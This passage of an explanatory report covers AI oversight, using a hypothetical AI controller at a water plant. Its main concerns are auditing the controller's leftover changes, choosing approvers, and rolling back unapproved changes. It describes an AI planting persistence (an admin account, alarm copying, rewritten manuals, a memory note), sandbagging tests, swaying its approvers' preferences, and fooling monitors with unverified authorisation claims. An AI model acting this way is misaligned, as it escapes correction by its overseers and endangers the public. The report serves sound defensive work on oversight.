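| Create a new login | 0.2 | 0 |
| Learn the date of the next maintenance shutdown | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Get operators to follow its advice on a disputed dose | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The rise is 0.35, and all of it comes from changes nobody approved. The sensor link adds nothing because it is present in both states. If the controller did worse on some goal in the actual state, the authority should count that difference as zero, so that a loss on one goal doesn't offset a gain on another.

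Independent testers should run the trials, using the controller's files and logs, because the controller could fail on purpose if it ran them itself. They can test the first three goals on copies of the plant's computer systems, but the fourth depends on people, whose habits nobody can copy or reset. Testers can only estimate the approved state for that goal, perhaps from operators who were on leave during the intervention.

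*Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* describes a gap in the original method that the new version has to close. An agent can often build a second agent without triggering the penalty, and the second agent can then become very powerful, because the penalty measures only what the first can achieve. At the plant, the controller could leave behind a program that adjusts doses to suit the controller's aims and accepts no commands from anyone. The controller itself would gain no abilities. A trial should therefore count as a success if anything the controller left behind produces the result.

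### Which goals to test

The measure depends heavily on the choice of goals. If the authority tested only the login and the shutdown date, the averages would be 0.15 and 0.05, and the rise would shrink to 0.10. Adding 16 goals that the controller never achieves in either state would cut the original 0.35 to 0.07, even though the plant would be just as exposed.

Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. According to *Be Considerate* (2021), later work needed only a single learned goal in SafeLife. A few goals are probably enough because an action that closes off one goal in a small world tends to close off many others. Random goals would also reveal an administrator account, since it helps with almost anything, but they probably wouldn't reveal a rule that copies one alarm to the controller, since that helps with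 very little.

Some researchers have looked for measures that don't need a chosen list. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, and shows that under four natural definitions many pairs of situations can't be ranked. For example, it is unclear whether a controller that can change doses has more power than one that can read customers' records. One way to force a ranking is to take every possible event, meaning any set of outcomes, find the highest probability the agent could give it, and average the results. But even ten outcomes make 1,024 events, and the average gives a trivial event as much weight as poisoning a reservoir.

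Empowerment measures how much information an agent's actions carry about what happens next, without referring to the agent's goals. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates it from records of agents' behaviour, averaging over the situations each agent's own behaviour leads to. This works poorly for an inspection, because a controller that left its account unused while people were watching could get a low score. Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment depends too much on how the researcher describes the available actions.

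The authority is better off choosing a few goals that matter to it, and good sources are the prohibitions on the list and the results that the people who drink the water would fear most. It should choose the goals before day 1, keep them secret from the controller, and look at the rise for each goal separately. In the example, the 0.7 for changing the chlorine dose deserves attention whatever the average is. A rise shows that the controller has kept some control over the plant, but a score of zero shows only that the testers found none for these goals.

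### Exit drills

The fifth question needs a practical test, because the staff may believe they can manage without the controller and learn that they can't only after it is gone. *Be Considerate* proposes judging an agent's side effects by what others can still do afterwards, and an exit drill tests what the staff can still do. They rehearse for one shift on day 20, and the decisive drill is on days 28 to 30, when they run the new dosing program alone.

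The drill is a valid test only if the staff can't call the controller at any point. Any unlisted jobs it scheduled must also be off, because they could do part of the staff's work unnoticed. The staff pass if chlorine at the outlet stays within its listed range throughout. Help from an ordinary contractor doesn't count against them, since the authority relied on contractors before the invitation.

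A drill in which no faults occur proves little. If the dosing system develops a fault once every 30 days on average, there is about a 90% chance that three days will pass without one. The organisers should therefore introduce faults safely during the drill, such as by sending false sensor readings to a training screen. The drill should also cover the night shift, when fewer experienced people are present.

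If the staff fail, the inspectors still have to find out why. If the controller rewrote the manual dosing instructions so that they begin with a call to the controller, that change is illicit persistence, because it makes the controller harder to do without. But if the two best operators have retired, the authority has a staffing problem that the controller didn't cause. When the dependence comes from an approved change, the change remains sanctioned, but the approvers should hear about the dependence before exit.

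Passing on day 30 doesn't guarantee that anyone will be able to dose by hand a year later, so Tang and Green's schedule of two drills a year makes sense. They also suggest counting ease of exit among the signs of a healthy arrangement with AI systems.

### Sorting the 180 changes

At the water authority, 120 of the 180 changes match an entry on the list and 60 do not. The controller made these 60 changes, which are separate from the 60 that other people or ordinary events caused. Of the 120 listed changes, four go beyond their listed form, and the other 116 pass the first three questions. Six of the 60 unlisted changes keep the controller in place.

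| Group | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| As listed | 116 | The repaired dosing program |
| Beyond their listed form | 4 | A sensor that is off by 0.08 mg/L where the entry allows 0.05 |
| Incidental leftovers | 42 | The open bypass valve |
| Useful but unlisted repairs | 12 | A new seal on a leaking pipe |
| Changes that keep the controller in place | 6 | The administrator account |
| Total | 180 | |

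Strictly, the four changes that went beyond their listed form and the 12 repairs are also incidental leftovers, since nobody approved them as they stand and they don't help keep the controller in place. They have their own rows because they call for different decisions. The staff can probably adjust the four changes to fit their entries, but the 12 repairs have to go to the approvers.

The six are the administrator account, the controller's authorisation at the chemical supplier, the monthly job that sends records out, the rule that copies alarms to the controller, the note in the AI assistant's memory, and the rewritten instructions for manual dosing. Only the first three would stand out in a search for unusual access. The alarm rule could be mistaken for ordinary safety equipment, and the last two are a few sentences of text.

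Incidental leftovers far outnumber these six, which fits what researchers have found in current agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that achieved their goal. The risk was highest when the instructions were ambiguous. *SysAdmin* (Azarm and Wei, 2026) had models look after a simulated Linux computer and checked for behaviour such as gathering resources or resisting shutdown. After correcting for errors in the automated grading, the estimated rate was between 0 and about 5%, depending on the model. Agents therefore seem to leave things behind more often through carelessness than through a drive for power, although the two tests measure different things and neither involved a system with a controller's abilities.

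Incidental leftovers can still do damage. For example, a bypass valve left open can let untreated water through without giving the controller any power. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tests how well coding agents work when they start from the files, software, settings and running processes that a failed predecessor left behind. Staff who take over a plant with 42 stray changes are in a similar position.

If the authority saved time by sorting only 20 of the 180 changes, picked at random, it would have about a 49% chance of missing all six that keep the controller in place. Sorting all 180 is slow, but most need only a quick check against an entry, which leaves more time for the 60 that have none.

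## Deciding who approves the new baseline

The inspectors have sorted the 180 changes, but the authorised approvers decide which ones stay. Twelve useful repairs aren't on the list of permitted changes, and even the six changes that keep the controller in place would become legitimate if the approvers accepted them. The invitation should name the approvers, because by day 30 a grateful manager, or the controller itself, could pick people who are likely to say yes.

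### Five candidates

The table compares five possible approvers for the water plant. The powers in its last column are a new proposal.

| Candidate | What it knows best | What it may gain by approving | What it may approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | How its changes work and fit together | Continuing access and influence | Nothing, but it may propose and explain |
| Requester | The plant, its budget and the purpose of the invitation | Less work, and proof that the invitation was wise | Changes inside the plant that give the controller no access |
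| Affected parties | Effects outside the plant | Better or cheaper water, sometimes at a neighbour's expense | Uses of their own property and data; they may object to anything else |
| Independent reviewer | How to test claims | Little, unless it hopes for more work from the authority | Nothing alone, but it may block a change until a public body decides |
| Court or public body | The law, and the interests of people who aren't present | A quick end to an awkward case | Continuing access, and any change in dispute |

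Even an honest controller has to stay out of the decision. If it could approve its own changes, every change it left behind would count as sanctioned, and illicit persistence would be impossible by definition.

The requester is the natural approver for most of the plant, since it has to run and pay for the result. But the managers who invited the controller want the intervention to look like a success. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar conflict in which people who use AI agents want a task finished but must also judge whether each step is safe. A manager who could save two salaries by keeping the controller's alarm rule shouldn't decide alone whether it stays.

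Affected parties may notice problems that everyone else has missed. A clinic, for example, may find that its filters no longer suit the water. But 400,000 people can't read 180 entries, and those who come to a meeting may not represent the rest, so affected parties are better placed to object than to approve. An independent reviewer has less at stake if the authority can't withhold its fee, but it doesn't answer to the public. Continuing access should therefore need the consent of a public body such as the water regulator, or of a court if the regulator pressed for the invitation.

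Pipe seals don't need to go through all five, and most changes need much less. The 116 changes that match the list are already approved, staff can adjust the four that exceed their list entries, and the 42 incidental leftovers are removed by default, so only the other 18 need a decision.

### Divided roles in remote attestation

Computer security has a detailed model for keeping such roles apart. A bank's server may need to know whether another computer is in a good state before dealing with it, and can't rely only on what that computer reports about itself. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes three roles for this situation. An Attester supplies evidence about itself, a Verifier appraises that evidence under a policy, and a Relying Party uses the result to decide whether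 to trust the Attester.

The Verifier also needs reference values, which describe the state the Attester should be in. According to Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2024), in *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, these can come from manufacturers, distributors or device owners. The roles could be assigned at the water plant as follows:

| Role | Task | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Supplies evidence about itself | The controller, through its log |
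| Reference Value Provider | States what the result should be | The approvers, through the list of permitted changes |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values | Inspectors and independent reviewers |
| Verifier Owner | Sets the policy for that comparison | The water regulator |
| Relying Party | Acts on the result | The staff who run the plant after exit |
| Relying Party Owner | Sets the policy for using the result | The authority's board |

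The IETF's draft *RATS Endorsements* (2026) lets the Attester suggest how to make a comparison, but the Verifier Owner makes the final decision on how to appraise the evidence. For instance, the controller could advise the inspectors to let a sensor warm up for ten minutes before testing it, but it could not decide that an error of 0.08 milligrams per litre is close enough to 0.05. If the controller also supplied the reference values, it could pass the inspection by describing the altered plant as the intended one.

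The water authority has one advantage because its staff take the snapshots and so don't depend on the Attester for all their evidence. But attestation only compares a system with reference values that already exist. The 12 repairs have none, so somebody needs the power to create them after hearing from the people affected.

### Final accounts in guardianship

Guardianship law has long dealt with the end of one party's power over another. A court may appoint a conservator to manage the property of a child, or of an adult who can't manage it alone. When the need ends, the conservator has to submit a final account. Receivers, whom courts appoint to run troubled businesses or property, commonly have to file a similar report with the court.

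The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 5-418* requires a conservator's account to list the property, the money received and spent, and the services provided. The conservator also recommends whether the arrangement should continue, but the court decides. Anyone who seeks a complete settlement of the account must notify all interested persons. If only the conservator represents an incapacitated person's interests, the court must appoint an independent person or agency to review the account. By the same rule, a controller's own survey showing residents are content wouldn't count as their consent.

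The Arizona State Legislature's *14-5419. Accounts; definition* requires notice to the protected person and their guardian. If the guardian is also the conservator, notice must go to a relative who isn't the conservator. The court may also order a physical check of the property. A water authority could add a similar safeguard by making sure that objections never pass through an inbox or AI assistant that the controller set up.

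California lets relatives, friends, creditors and other interested persons object, but they must state which items they object to and why, according to Public.Law's *CA Prob Code Section 2622*. This would suit a water plant where one gardener knows about one pipe. Nevada lets the court charge some of the cost to a person who objected in bad faith or against the protected minor's best interests, according to Public.Law's *NRS 159A.181*. This discourages careless objections, but it would be risky for a water plant because the threat of a bill could also deter residents who are honestly mistaken.

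A settled account usually protects the conservator from later claims. Massachusetts makes an exception for fraud or manifest error. In Nevada, the order isn't final against a protected minor who asks for an examination after their legal disability ends, and Justia's *2022 Oklahoma Statutes* (2022) contain a similar exception for people who were under a legal disability when they received notice. The same principle suits approvers who depended on a controller when they signed. They could have a right to reopen the decision after running the plant without the controller for six months.

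Conservators mostly leave behind money and property that a court can count, and they usually understand an estate no better than an accountant would. A controller, however, may understand the plant better than anyone in the courtroom, so a hearing without technical reviewers would give little protection.

### Before entry, during the work and after exit

Approval can happen at three moments. The first is before entry, when nobody relies on the controller yet. The requester and the public body approve the list, the criteria for later additions and the names of the people who will decide.

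During the work, the duty officer can give provisional approval to emergency changes. This approval only lets a change stay for now and shouldn't count as support for keeping it permanently. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners give permissions to AI agents, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Similarly, 20 provisional approvals in a month may reflect the duty officer's workload more than the merits of the changes.

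Final approval should come after exit, when the controller's access has ended and nobody has to fear that they will lose its help that night if they refuse. The authority should publish the unlisted changes it wants to keep, allow perhaps 14 days for objections, and decide by a date set in the invitation, since delay can help a controller.

Sometimes nobody will answer a request for approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an approval screen state that the agent will pause if the user doesn't respond. Pausing works for an action that hasn't happened yet, but the changes at the plant are already in place. The default after exit therefore remains that unlisted changes are not allowed to last. If removing a change would be dangerous, the case goes to the public body rather than being approved by default.

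Silence from affected parties needs a different rule. If every resident had to answer, one person who didn't open a letter could block a pipe seal. In Massachusetts, the court may settle an account after the notice period and any necessary hearing, even if an affected person says nothing, but that silence doesn't replace the court's decision. Arizona is stricter about skipping the review altogether. A conservator there can skip the final account only if the court excuses it for good cause, or if the protected person has died and all the successors waive the account in writing after receiving a statement that explains what they are giving up.

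### When the intervention has changed the approvers

These procedures all depend on the approvers still being able to judge for themselves. After 30 days with a controller, the board may know only what the controller has told it, and the operators may have grown used to a plant that runs itself. They might then sincerely approve changes they would have refused at the start.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for AI systems trained to satisfy human preferences. The usual methods represent a person's preferences with one fixed reward function. The paper instead uses a family of functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, including any beliefs, preferences and emotions that affect their judgement. The AI's actions can change θ. If no single policy is best according to every state the person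 could reach, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to choose which of those states to use when judging the AI's policy.

In their main example, an AI system can either show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But it also turns him into a believer, and every later exposure scores +100. If the system adds up his reactions as they occur, n exposures in a row are worth

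−100 + 100 × (n − 1)

This is positive from the third exposure on and reaches 2,800 after 30. By this measure, the best policy is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

A vote after exit resembles another measure that Carroll and colleagues examine, which scores everything by the person's final preferences. They say it gives the AI "carte blanche" for influence, because the earlier Bob's objections no longer count. The system gains by changing him even if it has only one step. A controller that needed a favourable vote on day 30 would have the same incentive to influence the voters.

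Judging everything by the preferences people had at the start, the obvious remedy, can lock those preferences in. If Bob begins as a believer, the system has to pull him back whenever he drifts away. It can also make people miserable. Another character, Derek, wants above all to be a poet, and a system that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he dislikes once he is living it. At the water plant, criteria from day 1 might require the staff to keep an old dosing routine they have since found to be less safe.

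The authority could also judge the new baseline by the preferences people would have developed without the AI. This option has similar weaknesses to the inaction baseline, because nobody can observe those preferences and the AI can't help people improve on them. The authority could use the preferences of operators who were on leave during the intervention as a rough substitute.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such measures and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious. The most cautious starts from a condition they call unambiguous desirability:

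EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

EU_θ(π) is the total reward expected from policy π, judged from cognitive state θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Every version of the person must consider the policy at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this condition. The examples are deliberately simple, so they prove that each failure is possible but don't establish how often it would happen. Carroll and colleagues assume that all the preferences are known, so the problem can arise even without missing information.

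An adapted version for the water authority would allow a change only if it met the criteria from day 1 and the approvers accepted it after exit. A new seal on a leaking pipe would pass both tests, and the controller's authorisation at the chemical supplier should fail both. If the approvers no longer want something that the criteria permitted, they can drop it. The difficult case is a change that the criteria rule out but the approvers have come to want, such as the rule that copies alarms to the controller.

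Fixed criteria protect the authority from persuasion, but people wrote them during a crisis, before they knew much about the fault. Operators who have since seen the alarm rule catch two real faults know something the board couldn't have known on day 1, but others may want to keep the rule only because the controller told them it was valuable. To help tell these cases apart, the authority can check whether staff can confirm their reason from records the controller didn't write, and whether people who never worked with the controller reach the same view from those records. It can also wait to see whether staff still want to keep the rule after a few weeks without the controller.

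The plant would lose a useful warning system during the waiting period. Waiting is still worthwhile where a change gives the controller access or makes the staff depend on it, because mistakenly approving such a change would let the controller influence the next decision too. For seals and pumps, the approvers can change their minds immediately, since a mistake there gives the controller no influence over them.

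### How carefully people approve

No cited study measures how well people approve a new baseline after an intervention. The closest evidence is about people approving AI agents' actions, and most of it is discouraging.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Many of these requests are presumably harmless, so the company also commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers each had one request changed to a clearly dangerous command partway through a session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figures to promote an automated check, which it says blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, an authority that asks its board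 to approve 180 changes in one evening should expect similarly few refusals of dangerous changes.

Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval but only 3% of requests for a single permission. They may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the gap suggests that approvers should see related changes together, with their purpose, instead of one command at a time.

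Advance rules help only if people use them to decide something. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, for example by reading private messages. One group had to allow or deny every action, a second decided only what an automated reviewer passed on, and a third wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". The first group approved 40% of the excessive actions it was asked about, the second 46% and the third 67%. The third group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to it later. Some participants may have wanted the extra actions, and the third group's figure leaves out those it had already forbidden. But the result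 is a warning about criteria such as "the board will consider continuing access case by case", which postpone the decision until the board is most dependent.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has checked properly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers code from an AI agent, some of which had defects that the standard checks didn't reveal. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with these defects (39%). In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

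Skill in the programming language was associated with better results, but experience with AI agents was not. People seemed more alert after a visible failure, but perhaps only briefly. They caught half of the hidden defects that came right after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The authority should therefore look for reviewers who know water treatment rather than AI enthusiasts, and give them enough time.

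The wording of the request also matters. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect on the files. At the plant, a board member could understand "pump 3 will no longer stop when an operator presses the button" but not "change register 40112 to 7".

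A dishonest controller could exploit all of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that tire reviewers out or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) proposes treating human attention as a limited budget. Its results come from a model, not tests on people, but the idea is easy to apply. The approvers should spend most of their time on the 18 changes that need a decision.

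### Whether automated monitors do better

The authority might use an AI monitor to check claims that someone approved a change. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested what such monitors do when nobody has verified the claim, using 11 language models, 40 risky actions and 16 safe ones. Each risky action, such as giving a contractor access to company data, would be legitimate with real authorisation.

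The monitors saw every action in four versions. The first included no claim about authorisation, the second included a claim labelled as unverified, the third included only the words "this action is authorized", and the fourth included a statement that someone had verified the authorisation. The table gives the average approval of the risky actions by four of the models.

| Monitor | No claim | Labelled unverified | Label removed | Labelled verified |
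|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two models followed the warning label, but without it they treated an unverified claim like a verified one. The other two approved almost everything that mentioned authorisation, even with the warning. The approval rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a hosted commercial model, rose from 6% with the label to 98.5% without it.

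Labels can disappear without an attacker. Hu passed labelled claims through one model that summarised them and another that shortened them for storage, as many agent systems do. Three monitors then approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with 5% or less when the label was intact. A better summariser kept the label's wording in 98% of cases but often put it at the end, detached from the claim. Two of the monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions.

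Telling the monitors to reject unverified claims solved the problem for some models, made it worse for another, and led Llama to refuse many legitimate requests. The label made monitors more cautious in general rather than better at telling good requests from bad. Hu wrote the 56 actions by hand and used mostly small models, so the percentages won't apply directly to a more capable monitor.

Hu recommends storing an authorisation's status as structured data attached to the claim, so that it doesn't depend on anyone's wording. The water authority could keep a register listing the approver, date and evidence for each change. The controller should not be able to write to the register, and monitors should read it directly instead of relying on a summary. An empty field would then mean nobody has approved the change.

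### Two reviewers at the water authority

Suppose the authority hires an engineer to check the inspectors' work. The engineer receives all 180 changes without the inspectors' labels and has an 80% chance of spotting each of the six that keep the controller in place. If these chances are independent, the engineer finds all six with probability

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

A second, independent engineer makes a large difference. Both miss a given change with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so together they find all six with probability

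(1 − 0.04)⁶ = 0.96⁶ ≈ 0.78

Two engineers raise more false alarms than one. If each wrongly flags 5% of the other 174 changes, one engineer produces about 9 false alarms and two produce about 17, which is a reasonable amount of extra work for the inspectors.

The assumed 80% may be too high. At the 39% that Dissanayake and colleagues observed, two reviewers would together find all six only about 6% of the time, and the authority would need seven reviewers to do as well as the two in the example. The authority can measure its reviewers' actual rate by slipping a few invented changes into the file.

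The calculation also depends on the two engineers making different mistakes. If both rely on the controller's explanations, one misleading explanation can deceive both. Suppose that for each change there is a 10% chance that the explanation fools everyone who reads it, and that otherwise each engineer spots the change with probability 8/9. Each still has an 80% success rate overall (0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8). But both now miss a given change with probability

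0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11

and they find all six only 49% of the time. Hiring more engineers barely helps, because even an unlimited number could not exceed 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

The explanations are still useful because some changes make little sense without them. But people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, so each engineer should record a verdict before reading the controller's account or talking to the other engineer. Anyone who then switches from refusal to approval should cite evidence that doesn't come from the controller. Two engineers who use the same AI assistant to summarise the files would have a similar problem, even if the controller never touched it.

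The managers had wanted to keep all 12 unlisted repairs. After the notice period, the authority approves nine, including the seal on the leaking pipe, and rejects three. A gardener reports that a rerouted overflow pipe floods the neighbouring allotments in heavy rain. The regulator finds that a new tank lining, which did stop a leak, is not certified for drinking water. An engineer notices that a pressure increase in one district, though popular with residents, puts too much strain on old household pipes.

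Nobody who can approve continuing access accepts any of the six changes that keep the controller in place. Some operators ask to keep the alarm rule, and the regulator tells them they may reapply after 60 days without it. The approved baseline now contains 125 of the controller's changes. Four more will be added once the staff bring them within their entries, and the remaining 51 must be removed.

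## Removing what was not approved

The approvers have refused 51 of the controller's 180 changes, and the staff now have to remove those 51. The instruction "put it back" is clear enough for an open valve, but it doesn't help with customer records that the controller has already sent to another firm.

The authority has four options for each refused change:

- Roll it back, as when staff close the bypass valve.
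- Let it expire, as when a hired pump goes back to its owner on day 36.
- Compensate for it, as when staff cancel an unwanted chemical order and pay the fee.
- Accept that nobody can undo it, and record the loss.

This set of options is new, but the distinction between rollback and compensation comes from 1980s database research. Staff should normally try rollback first, because compensation leaves a difference that someone has to judge. Expiry suits only changes that give the controller no access and whose end date doesn't depend on the controller. Recording a loss doesn't approve the change that caused it. The entry stays in the register as unapproved so that nobody later mistakes the damage for part of the approved baseline.

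### Which changes can be undone

In 2026, several research groups proposed classes of reversibility for the actions of AI agents. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes. The last two columns apply these classes to the water plant.

| Class | Examples from Zhai and colleagues | At the water plant | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (changes nothing outside the agent) | Reading a file | Reading the pressure log | None needed |
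| Reversible | Creating a file, setting a flag | Opening the bypass valve | Rollback |
| Compensable | Sending an email, booking a ticket | Ordering chemicals | Cancel and pay the fee |
| Irreversible | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data | Sending customer records to an outside firm | Record the loss |

Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensation. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but the result matters in practice. A cancellation clause agreed on day 1 would make a chemical order cheaper to cancel on day 31, but cleverer planning on day 31 would not.

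Real actions are harder to sort into classes than the table suggests. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A contract with a new supplier fails the second condition if the supplier has to agree to end it. The customer records fail the third, even if the firm deletes its copy.

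Their scale has five classes, from R0 to R4. R0 covers actions that only read. R1 requires restoring the earlier state, while R2 allows a limited difference that the person responsible accepts. Destructive actions within a closed system go into R3 by default. R4 includes deliberately delivering content to outsiders and any action the software doesn't recognise.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the scale to 536 tools that AI agents can use. Their draft ratings put 333 in R0 and 115 of the other 203 in R4. Sufi later reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, and 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher. A water authority should expect similar disagreements. When it is unsure how hard a change is to undo, it should assume the harder case until someone has tested the remedy.

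*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also describes software that works out, before an agent acts, how the agent could undo the action. The software assembles a sequence of undoing steps, scores each from 0 to 1, and gives the whole sequence the lowest of those scores. Suppose removing one of the controller's changes means deleting a login (1), cancelling an order at a 10% loss (0.9) and restoring data that nobody copied (0). The whole sequence then scores 0. The paper describes these sequences as hypotheses about recovery rather than proof that recovery will work.

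They also tested a rule that blocks any action scoring below 0.8. It raised the average task reward in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type, and it often lowered the scores of stronger models. A controller limited to reversible actions could probably repair very little, so the authority can't avoid the problem of removal by banning everything hard to undo.

### Other people's later work

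Restoring an earlier state can destroy legitimate changes made since. Suppose the controller rewrote the manual dosing instructions on day 9 to include a step for calling the controller, and an operator added a warning about a sticking valve on day 21. If staff restore the day 1 version, they remove that step but also delete the warning.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edits to small text files. Restoring the whole file recovered the starting text but erased later work by others. A more careful rule restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. The most useful method compared the original, the agent's version and the current version, and removed only the agent's edits. It preserved later work in a separate paragraph but left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also erased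 a row that someone had added later. The database then matched the first snapshot exactly, so an inspector who checked only for that match would have called the deletion a success.

The rollback method in *Revisable by Design* has a related weakness for this purpose. When the user changes the instructions, the software finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new ones, and undoes or compensates for everything from that point on. In 1,008 runs with one language model, this matched the quality of starting from scratch and threw away 14.6 times fewer completed steps. However, Zhai and colleagues considered only where to cut a sequence of steps, not whether to remove single steps from it. If the earliest refused change at the plant were a chemical order from day 6, the staff would also have to undo the repair that the authority accepted on day 18.

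The authority therefore has to remove the 51 changes selectively. For each one, staff should check what depends on it, using the controller's log and their own knowledge of the plant. They should then try the removal on a copy or during a quiet shift, and confirm that the approved changes still work.

### Restoring an agent and its surroundings together

Little research on AI agents deals with recovery. *Always-On Agents* examined 435 works on agents with lasting memory, permissions and other stored state, and found that they focus more on accumulating and retrieving this state than on governing, recovering or giving it up. The survey calls rollback "the rarest capability" in that state's life cycle. It describes its collection as a map of the field rather than a full census, so the finding reflects where researchers have focused, not how many commercial products have an undo function.

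Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built one of the exceptions. Their system saves a checkpoint each time the agent makes a decision,

dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ)

where cₜ is the agent's context (its instructions, past actions and the results it has seen) and sₜ is the state of its working files. An agent that gets stuck chooses an earlier checkpoint. The system restores the files and the context to that point, and adds a short note about what went wrong in the abandoned attempt.

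The system was tested on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 checks that the final result had to pass. The table gives success rates for the language model GPT-5.4 with parts of the system removed.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding; the agent carries on from where it is | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Agent's context not restored | 65.9% |
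| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Restoring the agent but not its files worked worse than restoring nothing. The changes from the abandoned attempt remained in the files, but the agent's context no longer held the detailed record of how they arose. The water authority would make the same mistake if it restored its drawings and manuals to day 1 while the pipes stayed as the controller had left them.

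One task illustrates the difference between rollback and compensation. The agent had to preserve six deliberately damaged files. An agent without rewinding accidentally overwrote them and later made six new damaged files. These behaved as required, but their contents differed from the originals, so the agent failed. Another agent restarted from the beginning 26 times, each time recovering the original files but losing its completed repairs. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the mistake and kept both the repairs and the original files.

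Zhuang and colleagues designed these 82 tasks themselves, and the gain was smaller on an existing set of tasks, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. Of 50 attempts that had already failed, AgentRewind rescued 30%, compared with 8% for continuing without rewinding. The system restores only the agent's working folder. It can't undo a network request or a call to an outside service, so at the plant it could restore an altered file but couldn't reverse a chemical order.

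The agent in AgentRewind chooses how far to go back and writes the note to its later self. That is sensible when the goal is to finish a task, but a controller with the same powers could preserve a change by choosing a checkpoint made after it. At exit, staff should therefore choose what to restore.

### What the controller still knows

Even a perfect restoration of the plant doesn't return the controller to its earlier state. The controller may retain knowledge of the pipe layout, the passwords it used and which operators give in when it insists. This knowledge can also be a leftover change, but it isn't among the 180 changes the inspectors found, because they looked for differences only in the plant.

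The classes of reversibility can hide this problem. *Revisable by Design* classes reading customer records as idempotent, so it needs no remedy, and the plant is indeed the same afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi partly address this. Once an agent has read data during a session, their software reclassifies as R4 any action that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. This restricts what the agent can send during the session but doesn't make it forget what it read.

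Some researchers keep an agent's knowledge on purpose. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, describe recovery as

(sₜ, hₜ, M) → (sᵣ, hᵣ, M⁺)

Here s is the state of the environment, h is the history of the current attempt and M is the agent's lasting memory. The method returns the environment and the history from step t to the earlier step r, but keeps the memory and adds new lessons to it, producing M⁺. In a test with simulated science experiments, agents succeeded 76.8% of the time with both rollback and retained lessons, 69.4% with rollback alone, and 70.5% with the lessons alone. Across three sets of tasks, the full method had the best average with each of three language models, beating the next best method by 3 to 6.6 percentage points.

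The lasting memory holds the goal, reusable facts about the environment, a history of past attempts and an analysis of the latest failure. It leaves out the current state because the rollback has just changed it. If an observation depended on an action that has since been undone, the agent should treat it as old evidence and check it again. A controller that returned to the plant after a year would need the same caution, because its memory may still show a bypass valve as open when staff closed it the day after exit.

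For these researchers, retained knowledge is a benefit because the same agent continues the same task. After an invited intervention the task is over, so somebody has to decide which knowledge may remain. The rule proposed here treats retained knowledge like any other lasting change, so it needs its own entry on the list. A reasonable set of defaults might be:

| What the controller learned | May the controller keep it? | What the authority can do |
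|---|---|---|
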